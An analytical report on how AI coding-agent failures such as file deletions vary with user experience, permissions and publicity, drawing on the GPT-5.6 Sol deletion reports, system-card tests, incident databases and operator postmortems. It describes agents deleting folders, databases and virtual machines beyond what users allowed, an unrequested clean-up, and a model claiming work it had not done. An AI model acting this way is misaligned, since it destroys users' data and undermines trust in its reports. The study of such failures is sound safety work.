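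The evidence is less direct than the table suggests. Support staff did not record how long each caller had owned the product, so Jalote and Murphy inferred the decline from how total failures followed monthly sales. They had to assume that customers installed the product in the month they bought it and reported a constant share of failures. The second assumption is doubtful if people stop calling once they know a workaround. They also assumed that downloadable fixes had a negligible effect, based on informal estimates that fewer than 1% of users downloaded them. The formula fitted product A with an average error below 10% but was off by more than 25% for product C.

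Under the fitted rates, the 4,618 copies of Product A sold in its first month would have produced about 220 failures, but customers reported 367. People who bought the product at launch apparently had a worse first month than later buyers. This may be a launch effect on top of the effect of time on the machine, perhaps because the first buyers were more demanding, but one month of one product is weak evidence. Jalote, Murphy and Sharma (2007) returned to the subject in a journal article, *Post-release reliability growth in software products*.

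Another measure of early experience is the share of customers who run into trouble within a fixed period. In *Interval Quality*, Mockus and Weiss (2008) measure the probability that a customer observes a failure within a certain interval after a release, and compare it with counts of defects in the code for six releases of a telecommunications product. For agents, the equivalent would be the share of users who lose a file in their first 30 days. This measure is easy to understand and hard to distort by counting one faulty script five times. However, it combines heavy and light users, so an analyst would need to compare people with similar amounts of use.

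Failure rates do not always fall over time. Dey and Mockus (2020) found that errors per user of a mobile app fell over time, but that reported issues per download rose for 45.8% of the packages they studied on NPM, a public library of JavaScript code. *Modelling Failures Occurrences of Open Source Software with Reliability Growth* describes three open-source products in which the community first spent time learning to use a new version, then found failures at a rapidly rising rate, and finally found few new ones over a long period. These figures count discoveries across a whole community, so individual users may still have had fewer failures as they gained experience. But they are a reason to doubt that reports must peak in the first days.

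Early users can also differ from later ones in ways unrelated to time. Li and colleagues compared 1.4 million machines running the released version of Windows 7 with 24,000 machines running one earlier test version and 34,000 running another. They counted crashes and frozen programs during the first seven hours of active use after installation, so every machine was at the same stage. Machines that ran more applications failed more often. Machines that came with Windows already installed failed less often, probably because of the kind of people who buy them. The five characteristics most closely linked to failure all differed between the test users and the later public. Adjusting for such differences improved the accuracy of the Windows team's forecasts by about 59%. People who seek out a new AI model could differ in similar ways from people who receive it months later as a default.

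How much of this applies to agents depends on why their failures fade. Jalote and Murphy expect users to escape the repeatable failures and keep having the random ones. A user can learn to avoid a menu command that crashes a program, but learns less from an agent that deletes a folder once and may do the same job correctly the next day. The first-month excess might therefore be smaller for agents. It might also be smaller because a person who changes models usually keeps a harness they already know how to use, whereas the customers in these studies were installing a new product. On the other hand, agents touch far more of a computer than a programming environment does, so they can run into more undiscovered hazards. The three Microsoft products support the idea of an early excess, but their sixfold or fourfold ratios shouldn't be applied to agents.

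### How people choose work for AI models

The saved-jobs mechanism assumes that people choose tasks to suit the model they have, and there is good evidence that they choose tasks to suit the tool. In an experiment that began in August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked 57 developers to list tasks they meant to do, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The experiment covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in a February update that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed had kept some tasks off the list because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others said they now attempted different kinds of task because they had agents.

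METR thinks this selection makes its estimate of AI's effect on speed unreliable. The same problem would affect any comparison of an old and a new model on whatever work people happened to give them. But the developers were choosing between AI and no AI, so the experiment doesn't show that people also hold back tasks for the next model, or that those tasks are more dangerous.

People also choose different models for different tasks. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) examined a million conversations from one week in February 2026, the week it released Claude Opus 4.6. Opus is the most capable and most expensive class of Anthropic model in that report. On the Claude website, Opus received 34% of tasks typical of software developers and 12% of those typical of tutors. For each extra $10 an hour a task would earn in the labour market, Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points,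 and by 2.8 points among customers who connect their own software to the models. This is stronger evidence for a lasting difference in the work each model receives than for a temporary one.

If users saved unusually ambitious jobs for launch days, their agents' longest stretches of work might jump at each release. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only 0.1% of stretches exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across model releases, which is weak evidence against a burst of ambitious work at launch. The figures are seven-day averages, which would blur a burst of two or three days. They also don't measure how risky the work was, since a short job can delete a folder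 as easily as a long one.

The same measure fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that people had returned from holiday and switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work, and that a doubling of the number of users had also changed the mix. If that is right, the time of year can change what agents do about as much as a release can. A model's first two weeks of use would be unusual if it launched just before a holiday, for reasons unrelated to its being new.

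Skilled users have more failures than beginners, at least in conversations with chatbots. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to rate about 27,000 conversations from a public collection, whose contributors had received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing what they wrote. When two large groups of near-identical conversations were excluded, 64% of conversations with the most skilled users contained some sign of failure, compared with 24% for the least skilled. The most skilled users also brought harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. After adjusting for complexity, length and subject, Potts and Sudhof found that greater skill was associated with more success.

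The raw and adjusted figures therefore point in opposite directions. If skilled people are the first to try a new model, its early failure rate could be high for the same reason theirs is, and the model would seem to improve when beginners later arrived with simple questions. Complaints would exaggerate this pattern. The problem was visible in the conversation in 59% of skilled users' failures, usually because they objected to what the model had done, compared with 12% for the least skilled. This difference in visibility probably matters less for agents that destroy files, since even a beginner will eventually notice a missing folder.

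Experience seems to help as well. In the Economic Index report, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and 4 points after further adjustments for the model, the country and the type of use. People may have learned to use Claude better, or those who got poor results may have left, so that Anthropic could no longer observe them. The report groups people by when they first signed up for Claude, so it does not show whether someone with two years' experience has a bad first week each time a new version arrives.

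Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Sessions met the strictest measure of success, which required evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 28% to 33% of the time when the user seemed to be at an intermediate level or above. Claude judged expertise from each session's transcript, so an accountant automating her own monthly accounts could count as an expert on her first day using Claude Code. The result shows that a model's success rate depends on who is using it, but it can't show how quickly the same person improves.

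### When growing trust adds risk

There is good reason to expect failures to become more common with time, as users take fewer precautions. A careful person starts a new agent on a copy of a project, reads every command before approving it, and keeps backups. After a month without trouble, she stops reading the commands and lets the agent work on the original.

Claude Code users loosen their supervision as they gain experience. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Suppose a failure is five times as likely in a session without approvals. The move from 20% to 40% would then raise the overall failure rate by 44%, with the same model and tasks.

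Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in. Interruptions can keep a slow mistake from getting worse, but a command that deletes a folder finishes before anyone can react.

Approving each step may protect people less than they think. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests, and describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The experimenters replaced an ordinary request in each tester's session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate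 fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. That decline happened within a single session, so a user's attention might recover overnight, but it still shows that a person can lose much of their protection without changing their permission settings.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. If experienced users replace manual approval with a check like this, their failures could fall as they give the agent more freedom, but failures could rise if they turn approvals off without a replacement. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a request for approval, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

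The work has also moved closer to live systems. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent on repairing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on running software, including deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. These figures cover all users, so new users may account for part of the change. But if individual users also hand over more of this work as they gain confidence, their agents will encounter live credentials more often in the sixth month than in the first.

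Hazards and trust could both affect the same person's failure rate. In the illustration above, most hazards are gone after ten or twenty sessions, while the change in approvals takes hundreds, so the failure rate would drop quickly at first and rise slowly later. Trust may also carry over from one model to the next. A developer who has run 750 sessions probably keeps her settings when she installs a new version, so the new model has wide permissions immediately. The cautious start applies best to people who are new to agents.

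None of these studies measures how agent failures vary with time on the machine. Companies may have the records to do this, since Anthropic can link one user's Claude Code sessions from start to finish. But Anthropic acknowledges that independent researchers must rely either on analyses designed to answer the companies' questions or on public collections that overrepresent casual use.

To measure how a model's first days on a machine differ from later use, a company would need to know, for each session, the model version, the number of earlier sessions that model and any other agent had run on the machine, the kind of task, and the agent's permissions. People install the same model on different dates, so on any given day some machines are in their first week with it and others in their tenth. Comparing the two groups on the same day keeps the weights and the state of the company's servers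 the same. People who install late may differ from those who install early, so the company would also have to follow each machine from week to week, including machines whose owners stopped using the agent.

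## User reports and the GPT-5.6 Sol file deletions

People outside AI companies rarely see session records, so they judge a new model mostly by what its users choose to post. In July 2026, within days of the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, users complained that it had deleted their files. The case is unusually informative because OpenAI had published a comparison of Sol with the previous model before the complaints began, and later explained how the most common kind of deletion happened.

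### The warning before the release

On June 26, OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6, a family of three models of which Sol is the most capable. The same day, it published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), which describes how it tested the models. The most relevant comparison in the card uses recorded programming sessions by OpenAI staff. Researchers cut the sessions off partway and had Sol and GPT-5.5 each continue from the same point. An automated monitor rated each continuation for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5.

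Because both models started from the same points, a difference in workload can't explain the result. But the experiment had weaknesses. Another model simulated the tools' replies, and a judge comparing Sol's continuations with the real recordings mistook the continuation for the real one 42% of the time (50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart). OpenAI's staff also tend to run models at the highest reasoning effort, which the company suspects partly explains Sol's persistence. Still, OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored Sol's actual use inside the company. It describes the absolute rates as low and cautions that outside use may differ.

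In one internal session, a user gave Sol permission to delete three virtual machines, labeled 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped their running programs and force-deleted working folders. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

Level 3 includes many things besides deletion. A narrower test in the updated July 9 version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is closer to the later complaints. Testers plant a user's own changes and data among the files an agent is working on, then check whether the agent overwrites them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for leaving them intact, and Sol scored 0.83. If these scores are shares of tasks, the rate of damage rose from 12% to 17%. The testers set out to provoke mistakes, so neither figure estimates how often the models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI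 also doesn't report the number of tasks. With 100 tasks per model, two equally careful models would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time, but with 1,000 tasks per model, they would do so less than 0.2% of the time.

On a stricter measure, which also requires the agent to complete the task correctly, both models scored 0.44. By subtraction, GPT-5.5 preserved the data but failed the task in 44% of cases, and Sol did so in 39%. GPT-5.5's entire lead therefore came from tasks it did not complete correctly. Perhaps it gave up sooner and so did less that could cause damage.

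The two models in the comparison may also have had different instructions. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra prompts urging caution, and it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. If GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 with the extra prompts, some of the gap could come from their absence. Customers who moved from GPT-5.5 to Sol on release day may also have switched models and lost the extra prompts at the same time.

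### Three reports and OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9. The next day, the technology investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he was running Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness for programming agents, in a high-autonomy mode called Ultra. During a clean-up task, a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts to do part of a job) misread HOME, a variable that holds the location of the user's own folder, and deleted that folder before Shumer stopped the process.

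On July 13, the developer Bruno Lemos posted that Sol had deleted his whole production database, and that no other model had ever done this to him. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes a screenshot in which the model attributed the loss to destructive tests it had run by mistake. A third developer, Joey Kudish, said that Sol finished his task correctly and then began a clean-up he had not requested. By his account, a sub-agent received a wrong or incomplete path and started deleting files from his home folder, though he had backups.

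Shumer's screenshot is stronger evidence than Lemos's because it showed the deletion command itself. Lemos's showed the model's own account of what it had done, and OpenAI had already caught Sol claiming to have done work it had not done.

By July 16, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, had replied that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports", in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). He wrote that the deletions most commonly happened when a user had turned on full-access mode without a sandbox or auto-review, an automatic check that rejects high-risk actions. The model then tried to redefine HOME to point to a temporary folder and deleted the real home folder by mistake.

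Redefining HOME is a sensible precaution because it keeps a test from touching the user's own settings, but it can make cleaning up afterwards dangerous. In a typical command line, a variable set for a single command returns to its old value for the next one. An agent could run a test with HOME set to a temporary folder, then try to remove that folder by deleting HOME in a separate command, which would delete the user's real home folder. This is one way to make the mistake Sottiaux describes, though he does not give the exact commands.

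Shumer's loss fits this explanation closely. Kudish also lost files from his home folder, but he blamed an incomplete path. Lemos lost a database, which has no obvious connection with HOME. Sottiaux's phrase "most commonly" allows for other causes. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed it to "almost always", so its readers could reasonably conclude that anyone outside full-access mode was safe.

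Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux's first list of remedies: new instructions to the model, more guidance towards safer permissions, and extra safeguards in the harness. He also promised a detailed post-mortem. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Decoder, says that by August 20 Codex checked the target of every deletion command before running it, and OpenAI had closed a route that let users enter full-access mode unintentionally. Daily News' unsigned summary, *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, adds that OpenAI trained the model further to avoid destructive actions. If so, the company changed the harness, the instructions and the weights, and a later fall in deletions would not show which change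 had helped.

### Was the model at fault?

The system card is good evidence against Sol because it came before the broad release, so neither publicity nor launch-week conditions could have produced it. Anyone who read it in June had reason, before seeing any complaints, to raise their odds that Sol would be more destructive than GPT-5.5. The unrequested clean-up in Kudish's case also resembles the behaviour OpenAI had described, in which the model goes beyond the task and treats anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

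The repetition of one mistake, redefining HOME, also suggests a tendency rather than chance. Agents can delete a home folder in many ways, so if the losses had been unrelated accidents, OpenAI would probably have found a different cause each time. But the tendency could come from the weights, from the instructions that Codex supplies, or from both, and only a count of how often GPT-5.5 did the same thing would show whether it was new.

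However, most of the deletions that OpenAI investigated happened in full-access mode, and a working sandbox should have blocked a command aimed at the home folder. Full access explains why the damage was so severe, but it explains an increase in deletions only if people used it more with Sol than with GPT-5.5. The mode was not new in July.

Even the size of the effect is hard to judge from the deletions alone. Suppose 90% of deletions happened in full-access mode. If 40% of all sessions used that mode, the deletion rate would be 13.5 times as high with full access as without it. If 85% of sessions used it, the rate would be 1.6 times as high.

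Other circumstances may have added to the risk. Both Shumer's and Kudish's accounts involved sub-agents, so a mode that relies on them could be more dangerous with any model. Some people may have had full access enabled without meaning to. Use was also growing fast, which alone would lead to more deletions. On July 14, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Sol's growth "insane" and warned of possible hiccups, according to The Indian Express.

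The evidence favours a real increase in reckless behaviour with Sol, which led to lost files when the model had full access. The evidence for the increase comes mainly from OpenAI's own comparison. It does not show that home-folder deletions in particular became more common, and these could have risen much more or much less than level 3 behaviour as a whole.

Above all, the failure rate per session is unknown. Sottiaux called the deletions extremely rare, but a rate can't be calculated from a handful of cases without the number of sessions. The public accounts also don't show how often GPT-5.5 deleted files under the same permissions, and they can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of time on the machine.

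An October 2026 report about Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is much weaker evidence than the Sol reports, because nobody established the cause. The Sol reports became stronger evidence when OpenAI found the same error in several of them. Replaying the Opus session from the same starting state might reveal the cause.

### Similar deletions with other models

Models had wiped users' computers before Sol. In March 2026, Codex users reported wiped drives in a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. Most who specified a model said it was GPT-5.4, and most who described their permissions had given Codex full access.

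The person who started the thread had worked with GPT-5.3 Codex without trouble. The next day he used GPT-5.4 in the Codex app for Windows and lost about 370 GB. He blamed the app and not the model, because he had sometimes given Codex full access inside other programming tools and had never lost a file there. But if most of his experience with those tools was with earlier models, he was comparing older models in other programs with a new model in the Codex app, and either change could have caused the loss.

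Other accounts in the thread complicate both explanations. One user lost a whole drive with GPT-5.3 Codex. Another said that the deletions began under default permissions, after an error message about the sandbox. A third had turned on full access only because Codex struggled to create files inside the sandbox. In that case, a problem with the harness led the user to grant wider permissions, which made the next mistake far more destructive. OpenAI would miss this chain of events if it looked only at the last command.

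Anthropic's models have failed in similar ways. Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code created a folder named "~" by mistake and later tried to remove it. On the command line, an unquoted "~" means the user's home folder, so the agent deleted that instead.

In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 deleted the developer Sebastien Guillemot's 700 GB home folder while testing a script for safe deletion. The test correctly identified the home folder as a dangerous target, but a clean-up step then reused the variable that held the folder's location and deleted the folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* notes that Anthropic's harness had moved the job from a stronger model, Fable, to Opus 4.8 for safety reasons. It suggests that Fable might have caught the error, but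 this is a guess until someone runs both models on the same test.

So this failure existed before Sol and outside OpenAI. A user who first sees a home folder vanish in July should therefore not conclude that earlier models were incapable of it. Sol may still delete home folders more often than other models do.

The same kind of loss can have a different cause. On August 4, a Windows user asked Codex to audit its old session files, and the agent deleted the user's home folder. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) traces the deletion command to Codex's own safety instructions. One of the session files contained the text of those instructions, and the program that runs commands ran it as code.

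The Documents folder on a Mac emptied on September 22, the day its owner first installed Codex, according to a friend's later posts to *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. The agent was working in a sandbox with approvals turned on, and its log contained no command to delete or move the folder. The system had changed the Trash five seconds before the app started its first session, and before the agent ran anything. The friend suspected the app. Anyone who counted every lost folder that summer as a deletion by GPT-5.6 would have included losses like this one.

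### What a count of reports leaves out

The number of public reports about a model depends on three quantities:

$$R = N \times p \times r$$

Here *N* is the number of sessions, *p* is the probability of a failure in each session, and *r* is the probability that a failure leads to a report. Readers want to know *p*, but they see only *R*. A difference in any of the three can give two models very different numbers of reports.

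Dan Luu, the programmer who tested caveman mode, estimates that a problem affects about 200 users for every one who files a support ticket. By that estimate, five tickets about deleted files would mean that roughly a thousand users had lost files. But people are probably more likely to report a wiped computer than a minor fault, so the ratio for deletions may be much lower.

The next table uses Luu's estimate for an old model in an ordinary month. The new model has twice as many sessions, and publicity makes each failure five times as likely to be reported. All figures are illustrative.

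| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 20 million |
| Failures per 100,000 sessions | 20 | 20 |
| Failures | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Chance that a failure leads to a report | 1 in 200 | 1 in 40 |
| Reports | 10 | 100 |

The new model has ten times as many reports and exactly the same failure rate.

Whether anyone notices a report depends a good deal on who writes it. Shumer's post had 4.5 million views, according to an article in the AI Incident Database's record. The March post about 370 GB of lost data, which described damage at least as serious, had seven likes on the forum. Readers who followed the news could easily believe the problem began with GPT-5.6.

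Users rarely post about uneventful sessions, such as one in which an agent cleans a folder and deletes only what it should. Near misses also go largely unreported, because a user may never learn that a sandbox or an automatic check stopped a dangerous command. A model that often attempts such commands but usually runs in a sandbox could therefore have a better public record than a careful model that people run without one.

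The most serious failures can destroy the evidence that would explain them. Two people in the March thread said the deletion had also removed their Codex chat history, so they could not supply the logs that OpenAI's staff requested. Investigators may understand milder failures better because those leave a record to examine.

### When publicity brings in more reports

After a few dramatic reports, more people know what to look for and where to post. One user who had lost 1.5 TB wrote in the forum thread that they had thought the problem was new with GPT-5.6 until they found the reports from March. OpenAI's staff had encouraged others in the thread to share their experiences, and another participant was asking for similar stories. This attention helps an investigation, but it also makes people more likely to report a failure, so the number of reports can rise even if the failure rate doesn't.

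Drug-safety specialists have studied this problem for decades, because they too depend on voluntary reports. In 1984, J. C. P. Weber observed that reports of side effects from new anti-inflammatory drugs rose until about the end of the second year on the market and then fell, even though doctors kept prescribing them. This is called the Weber effect. *Replication of the Weber Effect Using Postmarketing Adverse Event Reports* (Hartnell and Wilson, 2004) found the same pattern in American reports on drugs of the same type.

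However, *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System* (Hoffman et al., 2014) examined 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010, and most did not follow this pattern. An analyst who assumes that complaints about a new AI model must peak early and then fade could dismiss a real defect.

A case from New Zealand more closely resembles the release of a new model. In 2007, the manufacturer of a thyroid medicine changed its tablets' inactive ingredients and appearance but kept the active ingredient. According to *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009), the authorities received 14 reports of side effects in the 30 years before the change and more than 1,400 in the 18 months after it. *Impact of Television Coverage on the Number and Type of Symptoms Reported during a Health Scare* (Faasse and colleagues, 2012)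 found that reports increased after television coverage, especially for the symptoms that the programmes had mentioned.

Specialists call this kind of increase stimulated reporting, but it does not follow every warning. In *Stimulated Reporting* (2014), Hoffman and colleagues looked for it after safety alerts from the American drug regulator and found little sign of a general effect. This may be because an official notice to doctors attracts less attention than a television programme or a post with millions of views.

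The thyroid case also differs from Sol's because a symptom such as tiredness is common and easy to attribute to a new tablet, while an empty home folder is uncommon and not something a user would imagine. Publicity could still lead people to report old losses, or to blame an agent for damage caused by another program. An analyst could check for this by recording the dates of each post and loss, the model version, and the command that caused the loss. If publicity explained the rise, many of the new posts would describe losses that happened before July 9, involved other models, or could not be traced to a command.

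### The proportional reporting ratio

When exposure is unknown, drug-safety analysts often compare the mix of complaints instead of their number. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) set out the standard method in *Use of Proportional Reporting Ratios (PRRs) for Signal Generation*. Applied to AI models, it asks whether deletions make up a larger share of the reports about one model than of the reports about others:

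$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Here *a* is the number of deletion reports about the new model, *b* is the number of other reports about it, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for the comparison models. The following numbers are illustrative.

| | Deleted files | Everything else | Share about deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 30 | 170 | 15% |
| Other models | 20 | 380 | 5% |

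The ratio is 0.15/0.05, or 3. Evans and colleagues treated a combination as worth investigating if it had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts differ from those expected by chance) of at least 4. The example easily meets all three conditions.

The method removes some of the distortion in raw counts. If the new model has ten times as many users, or if its launch makes people more willing to post complaints of every kind, *a* and *b* grow by the same factor and the ratio stays the same.

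Publicity about deletions in particular still distorts the ratio. Suppose that before a widely read post, the new model had only 10 deletion reports and the same 170 other reports. The ratio would have been 1.1, which no analyst would have investigated. If the post then led 20 more people to report deletions, the ratio would rise to 3 without any change in the model.

The ratio also depends on how many other complaints the model receives. If the new model ignores instructions less often, and its other reports fall from 170 to 30, deletions make up half of the total and the ratio rises to 10, even though the model deletes no more files than before. If a model is worse in every respect, all its complaints may grow in proportion and the ratio stays near 1. Drug-safety specialists therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, not as an estimate of risk. A company that sees a high ratio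 for file deletion should check its session records next.

### Collections of incidents

The AI Incident Database gathers published accounts of harm from AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, and editors attach it to a numbered incident. Incident 1671 covers Shumer's loss, and its "report count" of four refers to four articles about that one deletion. Lemos's loss has a separate entry, also with four reports.

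If another accident has the same causes, harms and AI system as a known one, the editors can add it to the first entry as a "variant" instead of giving it a new number. Fifty people who lost their home folders through the same Codex error could therefore count as one incident, while two unusual, unrelated accidents would count as two. Ordinary incidents also need a report outside the database, which favours victims who can get a journalist's attention.

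The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news articles. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) combines several developers' complaints in a single entry, with an AI-written description. The same few days in July therefore produced one entry in the OECD's collection and at least two in the other.

METR, the evaluation organisation, also collects incidents. Collections like these preserve details that would otherwise vanish from social media, and they help investigators recognise a mechanism when it recurs. A company could turn each entry into a test for its next model. A single well-documented case in a collection is also enough to show that a failure is possible.

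User reports are not enough to rank models by safety, because they omit the sessions that went well and the failures that nobody reported. A model with few users could have no reports and still delete files a hundred times as often per session as a popular model with twenty reports.

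## Operators' investigations of reported declines

Unlike outsiders, a company that runs a model can trace a complaint to the servers, software version and settings behind it. Anthropic published two investigations of reported declines, in 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI published one in 2025. Most of the complaints were about bad answers and code rather than lost files, but the same methods work for any failure.

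### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's responses had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By late August the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, so Anthropic opened an investigation, which found three separate faults.

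The first began on August 5, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4.

A configuration error on August 25 caused the second fault, which occasionally made the servers choose tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question could have a Thai word in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Anthropic's notice about Opus 4.1 gave the duration as 56.5 hours. Willison wrote in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that the notice was worth recording because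 such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

The third fault could make the servers discard the most likely next token. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. They removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a deeper bug in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's TPU chips. The bug appeared or disappeared with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports consistent with the bug. It also reversed the change on Sonnet 4, although engineers never reproduced the bug there.

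Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

The first fault seems larger when measured by users affected than by requests affected. Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) reported on September 9 that the fault had degraded "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The post-mortem, eight days later, reported that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Both statements can be true. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted independently, someone who sent 50 requests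 would have a 33% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual errors were not independent, because once a request had reached a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. Some people therefore had whole sessions of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

### OpenAI's search for a decline in Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a model for its programming agent, on September 15, 2025. Over the following weeks, more and more people complained that Codex had got worse around the time of the launch. The company saw no immediate sign of a problem in its main usage figures or its own staff's experience. In late October it had a group of engineers spend a week only on proposing possible causes and testing them one by one. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the results.

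OpenAI first updated Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI also moved its own staff to the setup that customers used, so that they would encounter the same faults. It removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off, so that less could differ between users.

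The team then built statistical models of how user retention varied from hour to hour with the model, software version, operating system, time of day, servers, hardware and subscription plan. Some older hardware looked slightly worse. Direct tests on each type of hardware also suggested this, and OpenAI took those machines out of service. People stop using a product for many reasons, so retention is a crude measure of quality. But users don't choose which chips process their requests, so a difference in retention between chips is harder to attribute to differences between users than one between subscription plans.

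Most of the other tests found no problem. Engineers saw no decline when they tested every version of the command-line program since 0.40, web search, and two months of changes to the prompts. They also reviewed over 100 changes to the software that passes requests to the model. The only effect on the model's input was two extra newline characters around the description of the tools, which they judged harmless.

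They did find some smaller problems. A bug in the software that constrains the model's output made some answers switch language mid-sentence, and OpenAI estimates that it affected less than 0.25% of sessions. A more common problem arose in long conversations. When a conversation nearly fills the amount of text a model can take in, Codex has the model summarise it and start again from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance fell with each summary in a session, and the share of sessions with summaries was growing.

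One finding was that the model sometimes deleted a file and recreated it after failing to apply an edit. If the user interrupted the agent between the two steps, or the second step failed, the file was lost.

OpenAI concluded that no single large fault explained the complaints, which probably came from several small faults combined with changes in how people used Codex. Users were connecting more outside tools to Codex, for example, while OpenAI's tests favoured simple setups. Someone who gradually moved to longer conversations and more tools could therefore get worse results from an unchanged model. The investigation ended about six and a half weeks after the launch, but OpenAI does not say when each fault began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the company took to detect it.

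### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating new complaints about Claude Code. Users said the agent ignored instructions, took poor shortcuts and made more mistakes in complicated work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). On April 23, the company published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes in the harness and its settings.

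| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept clearing earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Claude Code had run Opus 4.6 at high effort since February, but some sessions took so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable, so the company made it the default and told users in a dialog box. Most people kept the default, and many thought Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic now calls the change the wrong trade-off.

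The second change was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a session had been idle for more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. A bug made the harness clear the reasoning again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff had not caught the bug. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because the bug arose only in sessions that had been idle and because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce.

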